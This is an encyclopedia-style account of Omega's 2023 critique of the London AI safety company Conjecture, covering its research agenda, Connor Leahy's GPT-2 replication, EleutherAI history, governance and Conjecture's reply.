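# Omega's 2023 critique of the AI safety company Conjecture, and Conjecture's reply

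## Conjecture, Omega and the exchange of June 2023

Conjecture was a London company that worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In June 2023 two anonymous authors writing as Omega published a long, mostly unfavourable evaluation of it, the second in the series *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs*. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety research is first published, and on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism (EA). EA is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. It supplies much of the money and many of the recruits for technical AI safety (TAIS), Omega's abbreviation for alignment research and the community around it.

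Omega judged Conjecture's research weak, thought the company had hired too fast, and questioned whether its chief executive, Connor Leahy, could be trusted. It argued that Leahy had added to race dynamics, the competition that pushes AI developers to move faster and take less care. It also warned that Conjecture might be acting unilaterally when it approached governments, taking steps alone that could harm others with the same goal. Conjecture called the draft a hit piece and attributed much of it to a disagreement over strategy.

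### The company in mid-2023

In its founding post of 8 April, Conjecture (2022) named Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour as its founders. Leahy and Black had helped to start EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built large language models and released them openly. Alfour had run Marigold, a firm of more than 30 people that worked on infrastructure for the cryptocurrency Tezos. Most of Conjecture's early staff came from EleutherAI or from independent research.

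Omega and Conjecture date the company's start differently. Omega put it in late 2021, with a team of four. In a retrospective on its first eight months, Conjecture (2022) gave March 2022, with three founders and five early employees. The difference slightly affects the charge of hasty growth. Omega counted at least 22 staff on LinkedIn in mid-2023, most of whom had joined in 2022. That is more than five times Omega's starting figure and almost three times Conjecture's. Growth had slowed by mid-2023, and Leahy gave a headcount of only 20 in February 2024.

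Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors. Its backers included Nat Friedman, former chief executive of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe; the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy; and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November. Conjecture had chosen to be a for-profit company because it expected to raise money faster that way while staying free to expand alignment research. The founders kept complete control. Omega later urged them to adopt springing governance, a rule that passes voting control to an independent board once a set trigger is reached.

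The founders first sought money from the usual funders of alignment work, but it did not come as they had hoped. Conjecture conceded in the retrospective that this effort had taken up senior people's time, and that the team had spent a few months making its research legible to funders, which slowed the research. It concluded that it should have built products and approached venture investors earlier. By November 2022 it was setting up a product arm called Lemma Labs, with a commitment not to build models beyond the state of the art for the sake of products. When Omega wrote its critique, Conjecture's product on sale was Verbalize, an automatic transcription service released in early 2023. Omega guessed that about a third of the staff worked on products.

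Conjecture also had a larger role in the field than a commercial startup of its size normally would. It was the fiscal sponsor of two training programmes in London, providing them with legal and administrative support. These were the London cohort of MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, and ARENA, which teaches the engineering skills that alignment research needs. The company recruited heavily from the EA movement. In 2022 its team spent a month in the San Francisco Bay Area getting to know researchers and grantmakers, and it threw a party for a couple of hundred people after an EA conference. Many of Omega's readers had therefore met people from Conjecture, and some were thinking of joining the company.

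### From interpretability to cognitive emulation

Conjecture's first research programme was broad. Omega described it as hits-based research, a strategy of trying many uncertain ideas and accepting that most will fail, in the hope of a few large successes.

Part of the programme was interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network is computing from the numbers inside it. Single neurons make poor units of analysis because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Conjecture's interpretability team looked for better units. Many networks divide their possible internal states into regions, called polytopes, and within each region the network acts as a simple linear function. In its best-known paper, the team found less polysemanticity when it used polytopes as units instead of neurons. Conjecture nonetheless rated the result's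 practical use as negligible, since it gave nobody a new way to interpret a network.

A later post by the team used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a model's internal activity into separate, more readable features. It learns to reconstruct that activity from a large set of features while using only a few at a time, which tends to make each feature represent one recognisable thing.

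The programme's conceptual work produced *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by janus, the joint pseudonym of two people then at Conjecture. *Simulators* describes language models as simulating whatever process fits the prompt. A model given the opening of a physics lecture continues it as a lecturer would, but on this view the lecturer is a character that the model is running, and the lecturer's aims tell you little about the model. This differs from the older view of an AI system as a single agent with its own goals. Conjecture also worked on the history and philosophy of alignment, and ran an incubator, Refine, whose five participants were meant to come up with radically new research agendas but, by the company's own account, did not.

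Conjecture's founding post announced that the company would keep its work private by default and review anything it published. In July 2022 Leahy published the company's infohazard policy, its rules for keeping secret any research that could speed up dangerous AI. The policy bound every employee. Conjecture hoped that other laboratories would adopt something similar, but by November it knew of only one that had, and that laboratory had done so privately.

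In their unusually blunt retrospective of 23 November 2022, Leahy, Black, Alfour and Chris Scammell wrote that most of Conjecture's efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". They announced shorter research cycles, faster and less polished publication, and a single unifying agenda in place of a portfolio of bets, and were still advertising at least nine jobs.

The retrospective does not name the new agenda, but Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) named it on 25 February. Cognitive emulation, or CoEm, aims to build bounded AI systems that reason in human-like steps. Developers usually make AI more capable by training a larger network on more data and finding out afterwards what it can do. Conjecture used the word "Magic" for any computation in a system that works in ways nobody understands, and it thought that each new ability gained by the usual method added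 more Magic. It proposed to build systems from smaller parts that people understand, use opaque components sparingly, and record where those components are. A system built this way should be good at chess for the same reasons a human is.

The systems emulate human reasoning rather than neurons. Conjecture accepted either a neural network or ordinary code for a given step, provided that the step produced what a human mind would logically produce and had no hidden side effects. As a test, it proposed that CoEm systems should be able to replace the human workers in any scheme without drastically changing how the scheme behaves. The hope is that people could keep such systems within bounds, because they have long experience of doing so with human-level abilities, through laws and institutions among other things, but none with anything much more capable.

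Conjecture conceded that CoEm would be a slower route to general AI, much as the chess computer Deep Blue took much bespoke human work and still played worse than AlphaZero, which learned by itself. It also conceded that CoEm would not stop a malicious user or solve alignment outright. The plan was to use bounded systems to speed up the research that might solve it. The proposal does not explain how to build such a system. Conjecture withheld nearly all the technical detail because, it said, most other developers were racing towards systems as powerful and general as possible.

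Leahy gave a fuller description only after the dispute, in *Conjecture: 2 Years* (2024). He wrote that the company broke a cognitive task into elementary steps, built hybrids of language models and conventional software to perform each step reliably, and then combined the steps into larger tasks. The aim was a system that might write worse poetry than GPT-4 but would carry out ten simple instructions in order, every time. The post gives no test results. Leahy dated the first ideas to late summer 2022 and wrote that the outlines became clearer around the turn of 2023, but that the company needed another year of incremental work to be sure of the direction. If that is right, Omega evaluated Conjecture at an awkward moment, when the old agenda was finished and the new one was still unsettled within the company and secret outside it.

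Conjecture lost staff because of the change. The two people who wrote as janus left in late 2022. Many of the interpretability researchers left after the switch to CoEm, including Lee Sharkey, lead author of the sparse autoencoder post.

### Omega and its series

Omega described its two authors as a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical person with experience in the EA community. They worked on the series unpaid, at weekends, and other people contributed to some posts.

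Omega said it was writing because newcomers to AI safety tend to apply to the most prominent organisations, and prominence depends more on money, press coverage and volume of output than on the quality of the work. People in the field criticised these organisations mostly in private conversations that junior people never heard, and Omega wanted to put some of that criticism where job applicants could read it. It gave most weight to an organisation's research output, then looked at strategy and governance. It defended its emphasis on faults by pointing out that organisations already make the positive case for themselves.

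The series covered organisations that received more than $10 million a year and had received little outside evaluation. Omega left out OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute because others had already criticised them at length. It set the $10 million threshold partly for fairness, since a large organisation can spare staff to respond. By Omega's own figure, Conjecture only just reached the threshold, with roughly $10 million in its one big year of fundraising. The first critique covered Redwood Research, a nonprofit safety laboratory with similar funding, whose research Omega rated well above Conjecture's.

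Omega wrote that its authors were anonymous because signing the critiques would be professionally unwise, and in the comments it also cited protection against retaliation. It warned readers not to assume that its authors were unbiased or had nothing to gain. Anonymity makes the charges harder to weigh, because some rest on confidential sources and the authors often could not mention what they had witnessed themselves without risking identification. A separate post on the EA Forum called on Omega to disclose its authors' funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest, and appealed to the right to face one's accuser.

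### The sequence of events and the two texts

Omega sent a draft to Conjecture and to a small group of experienced alignment researchers. In a letter, Conjecture's executives declined to answer the draft point by point, asked Omega to rewrite it as a set of questions, and objected that it drew on confidential discussions from August 2022 with about 15 regrantors (people who each receive part of a funder's budget to award as grants). Omega denied that most of its material came from those discussions. It refused to rewrite the draft as questions, but it made the tone more neutral, removed two details that might have come from the discussions, and printed the letter in full beneath its own text.

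Omega published the critique on about 12 June 2023, and readers were commenting by the early hours of 13 June. Over the next few days Omega revised the EA Forum version in response to commenters, and listed the changes in a log dated 16 June. On 18 July it added a general introduction to the series. The non-technical author had already admitted that not explaining Omega's purpose was a basic mistake.

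The critique therefore exists in two versions, the edited text on the EA Forum and the earlier one on LessWrong. The best-known difference is in the job advice. Omega advises against working at Conjecture in the LessWrong version, but in the EA Forum version it recommends most other AI safety organisations over Conjecture and describes the few people whom Conjecture might suit. Other edits made the critique harsher. Omega first allowed that Conjecture's research, taken together, might at best meet the standard of a workshop paper, the less demanding kind of academic publication, but concluded in the edited version that it would not. Omega also added a subsection on the team's thin research record. The first comments on the EA Forum post respond to sentences that are no longer in it.

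### After the exchange

Omega had announced that it would next critique Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and repeated the plan after the Conjecture critique came out. The Anthropic critique seems never to have appeared. In July 2026, Omega's LessWrong account still listed only the pieces on Redwood and Conjecture, the introduction to the series and a page of short notes.

Leahy led Conjecture until 2026. In March of that year he announced in a retrospective that the project was ending. He became US director of ControlAI, which he had previously advised. The nonprofit campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI.

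## Omega's case on trust, growth and control of the company

In *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs*, Omega first criticised the quality of Conjecture's research, then questioned Leahy's character and trustworthiness on four grounds, in order of importance: he and the company had misrepresented themselves to outsiders, his work at EleutherAI had added to race dynamics, he had overstated an achievement in 2019, and he had changed his position on releasing language models. Omega also argued that Conjecture had grown too fast, had no clear plan for reconciling profit with safety, and engaged too little with critics and the wider machine learning field. It recommended that job seekers generally prefer other AI safety organisations, and that funders give Conjecture no more money until the company had dealt with the main concerns. It advised Conjecture to take more care with officials and other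 important outsiders, and to describe its standing in the field accurately. It also urged people in EA and AI safety to consider how far they wanted to lend Conjecture legitimacy.

Omega's advice to funders would have changed little in practice, because the main EA funders had mostly turned Conjecture down or given it far less than it asked for, and Omega largely agreed with them. It added that any future EA money should depend on a change in how the company was governed. Omega counted a stall at EA career fairs, events at community venues, and Conjecture's sponsorship of MATS and ARENA among the things that gave the company legitimacy. It thought the sponsorship might make participants reluctant to criticise the company and more willing to join it, and it suggested that both programmes find a neutral sponsor. It did not want the community to shun Conjecture, and it encouraged people to keep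 reading the company's research and debating its staff.

The evidence varies a good deal by charge. Anyone can check the 2019 episode and most of the EleutherAI history. But the charge of misrepresentation, which Omega ranked highest among its charges about Leahy, depends almost entirely on people Omega would not name.

### What investors heard

Omega worried that Leahy would tell each person whatever story they would find most compelling. For example, it reported that an experienced safety researcher recalled Leahy saying he would tell investors that the company was very interested in making products, although its main focus was AI safety. Omega said it had heard other credible complaints about Conjecture's dealings with funders, and it made a similar charge about its dealings with officials. It gave no further details because its sources had asked for confidentiality, and it acknowledged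 that this made the charge hard for Conjecture to answer.

Marius Hobbhahn, an alignment researcher who wrote that he had no stake in defending the company, had heard otherwise. He understood from conversations with current and former staff that Leahy had been very direct about wanting to reduce existential risk. To the best of his knowledge, every investor knew what they were investing in. He added that people who invest as individuals often have motives besides profit.

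Omega replied that its sources had spoken either to investors directly or to Conjecture leaders who took part in the negotiations. It also pointed to Nat Friedman, a backer who had expressed scepticism about AI safety and strongly favoured open source, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of secrecy. But it narrowed its charge to the claim that the pitch gave the impression of a company focused mainly on products. It did not claim that Leahy had hidden his alignment plans or his interest in existential risk, since he discussed both in public, and it allowed that Conjecture might have been more open with some investors than with others. When Omega asked how close Hobbhahn's informants had been to the negotiations, he said he could not share that.

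The narrowed claim is compatible with most of what Hobbhahn had heard. A founder can tell an investor that he fears human extinction and still spend most of the meeting on products, and Conjecture later built some. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought it reasonable to assume that investors want profit and saw no strong reason to think that Omega was the one that was wrong, though he later called Hobbhahn's position reasonable too. Another commenter, who had considered writing a critical post about Conjecture, shared Omega's concern but named no source, so it is unclear whether this is independent support. Neither side quoted an investor on what Leahy had said. That leaves a second-hand report of a difference in emphasis, which is much less than Omega's headline charge suggests.

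### The GPT-2 replication

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but at first withheld the largest version, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), because it feared misuse. Leahy, then an undergraduate in Munich, set out to build a copy of it. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, published that June, he wrote that the project had taken about 200 hours of work, free computing time from Google, and €600–800 in cloud services. He planned to release the full model on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to.

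Omega's complaint was that the copy turned out far weaker than the original, so Leahy had claimed a replication that he had not achieved. The comparison rests on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th word of a text before seeing it, then over $N$ words

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

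Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a random pick from 20 equally likely words.

On WikiText2, a standard test made of Wikipedia text, Omega reported a perplexity of 43.79 for Leahy's model, 18.34 for the full GPT-2 and 29.41 for the smallest GPT-2. The reciprocal of perplexity is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct word, which was 2.3%, 5.5% and 3.4% respectively. Leahy's model predicted this text worse than the smallest GPT-2, which has about a thirteenth as many parameters.

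Omega's GPT-2 figures match those in OpenAI's paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). The figure for the copy comes from Leahy's public correction, *Addendum*. There he also reported results on two tests that Omega left out: LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a long passage, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of text.

| Perplexity (lower is better) | WikiText2 | LAMBADA | Penn Treebank |
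|---|---|---|---|
| Leahy's copy | 43.79 | 109.47 | 202.29 |
| Smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) | 29.41 | 35.13 | 65.85 |
| Full GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 18.34 | 8.63 | 35.76 |
| Best result before GPT-2 | 39.14 | 99.8 | 46.54 |

Omega compared the models on WikiText2, the test most favorable to Leahy. The copy's perplexity there was one and a half times that of the smallest GPT-2, compared with about three times on the two tests that Omega omitted.

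In the same correction Leahy admitted that his metric code was flawed, that he had let training and evaluation data mix, and that he had used metrics whose mathematics he did not understand. The flawed code probably did not produce the 43.79, because he was apologising for metrics he had already shown. He then thanked OpenAI for help that made it "safe to say" his model was weaker, and gave the new scores as the result. He did not say who ran the tests or with what code. He also put GPT-2 at 18.67 on WikiText2 instead of 18.34, a difference too small to matter.

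Omega also made a small mistake here. It wrote that Leahy had evaluated only a half-trained version of the model, but Leahy wrote that he had used that version to generate his sample texts. He had also been fairly open from the start. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he listed the known differences between his model and OpenAI's, including the training algorithm and the data, and said he had seen little reason to keep separate texts for evaluation. He published the correction on 13 June 2019, a week after his long essay explaining why he planned to release the model.

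Conjecture objected that the draft treated mistakes Leahy had publicly admitted as signs of low integrity, and Omega then made his admission clearer. Omega also wrote that even a partial copy was impressive for an undergraduate, but it still concluded that the episode showed a lack of care about accuracy and that it had seen no sign of a dramatic change in his behaviour since. Leahy did overstate his work, but this is weak evidence about him as a chief executive four years later, because he found out within a week that he was wrong and wrote that he had done "something stupid".

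### EleutherAI and Stability AI

EleutherAI began in 2020 with a plan to build and release large language models so that more people could do safety research on them. According to Omega, several people in the field privately warned Leahy and EleutherAI that an open-source collective would be hard to control. One was Dan Hendrycks, founder of the Center for AI Safety. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, was active on EleutherAI's chat server and, as Omega understood it, recruited much of his first team there. Stability raised $100 million. It credited EleutherAI with supporting the first version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022, and StableLM, a language model released in April 2023. In return, Stability supplied much of EleutherAI's computing power and employed key EleutherAI staff. Mostaque said in February 2023 that EleutherAI had "basically split into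 two", with the people who worked on capabilities at Stability and those who worked on alignment at Conjecture.

Much of this history is public. The dispute was over what it meant for the AI race. Omega argued that another company pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would intensify competition, and that open release would make a moratorium on AI development much harder, perhaps impossible, to enforce.

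One commenter accepted that open release could make a moratorium harder to enforce, but asked for evidence that more competitors make AI advance faster. Competition could instead slow progress, because training a leading model takes a great deal of capital and rival firms split the available money. Cheap or open alternatives also lower the profits any one firm can expect, which limits how much investors will put in and for how long. The commenter suggested that much progress in information technology had come from research concentrated at Bell Labs, the laboratory of the American telephone monopoly, and wondered whether breaking up the monopoly sooner would have sped up that progress. The commenter did not know which view the evidence supported. Omega did not reply, and its critique gives no evidence that Stability's existence made anyone else move faster. Stability itself said it had contributed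 little to better algorithms.

Omega's argument about open release is stronger. In February 2022 EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, which it believed to be the largest publicly accessible model of its type. Omega conceded that safety researchers had made good use of EleutherAI's models, including in a well-known study that located and edited facts stored inside GPT-J. But it thought EleutherAI had mostly failed at its safety aims and had helped capabilities more than safety, partly because its sponsors wanted access to powerful models. CoreWeave, for instance, gave EleutherAI computing power and then sold access to the resulting models.

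Omega worried that Leahy seemed to be repeating this strategy at Conjecture by expanding before he had alignment results and taking money from investors with other aims. It thought Conjecture had contributed far less to the race than OpenAI or Anthropic. When a commenter was unsure whether Omega saw anything redeeming in Leahy or Conjecture, Omega listed things that might improve its opinion of Leahy, including an acknowledgement of his part in Stability's formation.

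### From open release to secrecy

Leahy had changed course on openness several times. By early June 2019 he had published his training code and two smaller models. (Omega dates this to July, but *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* already offers them for download.) He then dropped his plan to release the largest model, partly because of conversations with OpenAI staff and with Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He released the model that November, a week after OpenAI completed its own staged release with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In 2021, at EleutherAI, he argued that releasing large models would help alignment. In July 2022 he published Conjecture's infohazard policy, which Omega called one of the most restrictive at any AI company and stricter than Omega would recommend.

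Omega doubted that Conjecture's secrecy policy would last, though it did not object to the secrecy itself. To the best of Omega's knowledge, the policy had no legal force, and either Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn it, perhaps under commercial pressure. This mattered because, in Omega's account, Conjecture had repeatedly offered the policy as a reason to trust it over other laboratories.

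Under the policy, Conjecture also kept its projects separate from one another, and only Leahy, as "appointed infohazard coordinator", had access to all of them. Staff who do not know what their company is doing cannot easily object to it or resign over it, and Omega regarded such resistance as one of the main checks on technology companies. It cited the employee protests that led Google to withdraw from Project Maven, a military AI contract, and the researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Omega was unsure how serious the problem was at Conjecture.

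One commenter thought the charge of inconsistency was so weak that it made the rest of the critique less credible. The commenter argued that people ought to change their minds when they get new evidence, and will stop doing so in public if critics count it against their character. Omega answered that Leahy had gone from one extreme to the other without substantial new evidence and with little public explanation. It offered both a charitable reading and a cynical one, in which he had favoured openness at EleutherAI, where it brought money and standing, and secrecy once he worked among more cautious people. The commenter called this unfair and added that organisations, including OpenAI, reverse themselves all the time. Another reader thought the charge depended on whether Leahy had really changed his mind or had never been sure, and did not know which.

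Omega's answer is too strong in two respects. Leahy publicly explained his 2019 decision to withhold the model at length, and some relevant evidence arrived before the 2022 policy. In its letter, Conjecture described the models at issue as small and "pre-Chinchilla", referring to DeepMind's early 2022 finding that a smaller model trained on more data could outperform a much larger one. This finding was a reason to be more careful about releasing modest models, though Conjecture's letter did not give it as Leahy's reason. Omega's point that the policy lacked legal force holds whatever Leahy's motives were. Even one of Omega's harshest critics in the thread agreed that this was bad, while insisting that such a policy was better than none.

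### Hiring before results

Omega thought Conjecture believed that its results were good for so young a company and that more people would improve them by testing more ideas. Omega disagreed on both points. It wrote that other groups with similar experience had done better, some with much less money. Its concrete example was Redwood Research, which had received about as much money as Conjecture, according to Omega's own footnote. The example therefore supports the claim about better results but not the claim about less money.

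Omega countered the second belief with a standard rule for startups, which is to stay small until you have a product that people want. Conjecture's equivalent was a research direction that looked promising. A larger team spends more of its time on management, and its members defend projects they have already invested in, which makes it harder to change direction. Omega expected the problem to be worse in alignment research, because a research group may not know for years whether its approach is any good, whereas a startup soon finds out whether customers are buying. Alfour was the only founder with much relevant experience of scaling an organisation. Omega advised Conjecture to stop hiring junior staff, keep its product and governance teams lean, and consider shrinking before it grew again.

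Hobbhahn replied that advice on when to hire depends on facts an outsider usually cannot see. On LessWrong, one reader thought fast growth made sense for a company that meant to stay slightly behind the state of the art, because that takes many engineers. A second reader doubted that Conjecture could manage this yet with CoEm and feared that growing too fast would weaken its security, but did not know how serious the problem was. A third thought Conjecture needed more staff and money for its plan to have a chance.

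Conjecture had already made the change of direction that Omega warned about, moving from its first research programme to CoEm when it had about 20 employees. Its size did not prevent the change, but many of the interpretability researchers it had hired for the abandoned programme left. That is roughly the harm Omega had in mind, although a smaller company would have lost specialists too. Omega also believed that growth had slowed in 2023 mainly because Conjecture could not raise enough money for its plans, which would mean that the company had not chosen to hold back.

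### Founder control and the comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic

As Omega understood it, the founders held most of the voting shares and venture investors owned about a third of the company. Conjecture had sought a second large round of funding from EA-aligned investors, largely failed, and turned further towards commercial ones. Omega expected the commercial investors to want profit, which it thought could draw Conjecture into the AI race. If Conjecture found a promising product, competitors could copy it and run their version on the best models available. Conjecture would then have to train frontier models itself or pay a frontier developer for access, and either choice would feed the race. Omega allowed that some products might be too hard to copy for this to happen, but saw no sign that the transcription service Verbalize was one of them.

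Omega proposed springing governance as a safeguard. Once a trigger was met, the founders and investors would lose their votes to the independent board but keep their financial stakes. The trigger could be a set valuation, a set amount of investment or signs that AGI was close. Omega wanted Conjecture's governance to be at least on a par with that of OpenAI and Anthropic. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial arm, which capped its investors' returns. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) and reportedly had an outside committee with power over the membership of its board. Omega admitted that it knew too little to rank these two structures, but thought both were better than an ordinary company's.

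The commenter who had defended the infohazard policy called this comparison "just absurd". The commenter wrote that OpenAI might prove the most destructive organisation to date, and that its charter had not stopped it from becoming a for-profit company. Anthropic's board, the commenter added, was so obscure that an online search had not turned up its members. If OpenAI did turn out to have excellent governance, the commenter would conclude that governance mattered little. Omega replied that it was comparing legal structures. It was worried about both companies despite their structures, and more worried about Conjecture because it had none. The reply is consistent, but it does not answer the commenter's main point. Omega itself considered OpenAI "extremely harmful for the world", so in its own view a better structure had not produced better conduct.

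OpenAI's structure was tested five months later, on 17 November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the kind of legal power that Omega valued, but their decision was reversed because the employees could take most of the company's value elsewhere and Microsoft was ready to hire them. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation and dropped the cap on returns. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint the directors but held only about a quarter of the shares.

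Anthropic's arrangement has had no comparable public test. Later in 2023, the company explained that a trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, would gradually gain the power to elect most of the board. It also said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trust's consent.

OpenAI was therefore a poorer model than Omega supposed, but founder control still compares poorly with it, because no outsider at Conjecture had the power even to attempt what OpenAI's directors attempted. The crisis also exposes a weakness in springing governance. If an independent board takes over only when the company has become very valuable, or when AGI seems near, staff and investors have the most to lose by obeying it at that point.

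## Conjecture's reply and the dispute over strategy

In their letter, included in the appendix to *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs*, Conjecture's executives objected to how Omega had written and sourced the draft. They also argued that people who disliked Conjecture's strategy were turning a disagreement about AI into an attack on the company's reputation.

### The objections to the draft

Conjecture called the draft a hit piece, "whether intentional or not", and wrote that its negative framing made a useful discussion of details impossible. It said the draft contained inaccuracies, criticized strategies Conjecture had already dropped, and described private conversations too vaguely for it to respond. Conjecture also thought the draft relied heavily on criticism of Leahy and said nothing good about him. Omega had also called his release of small models rash, but conceded elsewhere that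 his arguments for releasing them were plausible.

Conjecture agreed that its research output had been weak and pointed out that it had already said so publicly. But it objected that Omega had not tried to engage with its current direction, cognitive emulation. Omega answered, correctly, that there was little public information to engage with, which was Conjecture's own doing. Conjecture had suggested that Omega ask about its plans before writing its assessment. Omega could have done this and still published a critical assessment.

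Omega instead kept the format and changed the tone, especially in the passages on Leahy. In the published text, Omega describes him as highly driven, credits him with changing his mind on safety questions, and welcomes his public advocacy. Omega also reworked the passage on releasing models. The draft never became public, so outsiders cannot judge how accurate the label "hit piece" was.

Readers disagreed about whether it fitted the published version. One commenter thought it did, and Hobbhahn had "a nagging feeling" that it might, although he thought many of the criticisms raised relevant points. Omega later reflected on the reception in *Omega's Shortform*. One reader replied that the critique felt more personally judgemental than the critique of Redwood, and that some of it seemed to violate privacy, though the reader could not quite say how. Another reader disagreed strongly with both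 critiques but thought the evidence about Leahy's character was the most important part of the Conjecture critique. After the collapse of FTX, that reader wanted more people to scrutinise prominent figures in the field.

Conjecture offered to debate any part of its strategy in public and to help create a questionnaire about plans for every AI organisation to answer. It had already hosted discussions with key people in the field to find the points on which they really disagreed and to publish as much as possible. Miotti (2023) collected these exchanges in *2022 Conjecture AI Discussions*. *Retrospective on the 2022 Conjecture AI Discussions* argued that groups cannot coordinate until they know one another's positions.

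Omega declined the debate for lack of time and did not take up the questionnaire. Conjecture had suggested that its reputation for ignoring criticism came partly from sometimes refusing to debate people off the record. Omega replied that its complaint was based instead on the experiences of several people it knew who had tried to give Conjecture negative feedback privately. It wrote that staff had sometimes missed the point, become defensive or implied that the critic had ulterior motives. Conjecture's offers did not really answer this complaint, since a company can enjoy public debate and still take private criticism badly.

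### The confidential discussions of August 2022

Conjecture's most serious objection concerned Omega's sources. It believed that most of the draft came from discussions and documents it had shared in August 2022 with about 15 regrantors and the team of the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaking programme that Bankman-Fried financed. Conjecture reasoned that either someone had leaked this material or one of Omega's authors had taken part in the regranting. Either way, it wrote, someone had broken a mutual promise of confidentiality. It added that it had let these people audit its strategy in more depth than almost any other safety organisation had allowed, and that they had contributed to the opinion that Conjecture was not open.

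Omega replied that over 90% of the critique was based on public information and its authors' own impressions. It listed three parts of the draft that Conjecture might have had in mind. Omega removed two of them, the figures for Conjecture's growth plans and a reference to a conversation about the company's original research priorities. It kept the third, the section on how Conjecture represented itself to outsiders, and said that the information in it had not come from the August discussions.

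The 90% figure does not measure how much of the critique a reader can check, because it includes impressions that Omega had formed in conversation with Conjecture and others in the field. It also doesn't measure importance, and the most serious charges take up a small share of the text. Still, most of the published critique deals with public posts, models and company history, so Conjecture's claim about "most of the content" is hard to believe unless the draft was very different. Omega never explained how it had learned the details it removed, so whether there was a breach of confidence remains unresolved.

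Conjecture said it would be happy to publish the whole Slack discussion if the other participants agreed. Omega encouraged Conjecture to share its past plans. Conjecture seems never to have published the discussion or a point-by-point answer to the critique. It had also planned to publish the letter itself, but seems to have left that to Omega.

### Who was driving the race

Conjecture countered that its disagreements with AI safety circles in the San Francisco Bay Area were "bleeding into reputational accusations". It had criticised EA figures for funding and supporting OpenAI and Anthropic, and it thought OpenAI should not have released GPT-4. It also worried that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that had tested the model for dangerous abilities, had made the release look safer than it was. Conjecture suspected that the warnings about its "unilateral action" came from the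 friction these views had caused.

Omega had blamed Leahy for adding to the race between AI developers. Conjecture replied that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were openly building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, because they had always wanted to, not because the market was forcing them. According to the reply, Anthropic had predicted in a pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". No leader of the three companies had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Conjecture concluded that anyone who wanted to slow the race should push for a ban on developing superintelligence and strongly oppose the organisations trying to build it, whereas Omega was recommending them as employers.

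Omega replied that it shared much of this concern. It was worried about EA support for AGI companies and found Conjecture's view of ARC reasonable. It did not think such opinions were controversial enough to have lost Conjecture its standing, and wrote that they "did not factor into our critique". It added that the faults of other companies did not negate Conjecture's. It did not say whether it supported a ban.

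Omega was right that a company can be correct about whom to oppose and still mislead investors or do poor research. A dispute over strategy also cannot explain the GPT-2 figures or a weakness in research that Conjecture admitted. It could explain why critics saw Conjecture's approaches to governments as unilateral when they might have welcomed the same approaches from a group they agreed with. Omega's denial is hard to test on this point because nobody knows who its authors were or where they worked.

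### Safety jobs at frontier companies

Conjecture somewhat overstated Omega's career advice. In the LessWrong version of *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs*, Omega recommended the alignment teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, along with several nonprofits and academic groups, and generally advised against jobs advancing capabilities at those companies. Conjecture's objection still has force if alignment staff help a company that is racing, which they may do by improving its reputation and products. For example, Omega cited Paul Christiano's work on training AI systems from human preferences as a practical advance in alignment, and developers used that technique to turn language models into popular chatbots.

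Safety and capabilities are also hard to separate in recruitment. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a later EA Forum post, pursues Conjecture's line of argument. It criticises 80,000 Hours, an EA careers service, for listing jobs at AGI companies. Some of these jobs looked like policy lobbying or engineering support, and the service had listed positions at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety without warning applicants about the companies' risky behaviour.

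Part of the case for taking such jobs is the safety research that frontier companies have produced. Omega's list of safety research that had impressed it included two examples from Anthropic. One was constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticise and revise its own answers using written principles. The other was a study of how small networks store more features than they have neurons. Researchers at a frontier company can also study its newest models and object to its decisions from inside. Omega had described staff resistance as an important check on technology companies. But that check depends partly on the threat of resignation, so it supports taking these jobs only if people are prepared to resign.

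In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies, giving Conjecture's position a far more eminent supporter than it had in 2023. The companies had changed greatly in those three years, which changed the balance between what an employee could prevent and what they helped to build. His call therefore does not show that Omega's advice was wrong in 2023.

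### Expertise and standing with officials

Omega's charges about policy outreach were among its most serious and least documented. It understood that Leahy often spoke to British policymakers. It had heard that Conjecture presented itself to government as a group of respected AI safety experts, "when in reality they are not", and that its outreach was reducing policymakers' goodwill. Omega feared that this would prevent other groups from forming important relationships. It withheld the details to protect its sources.

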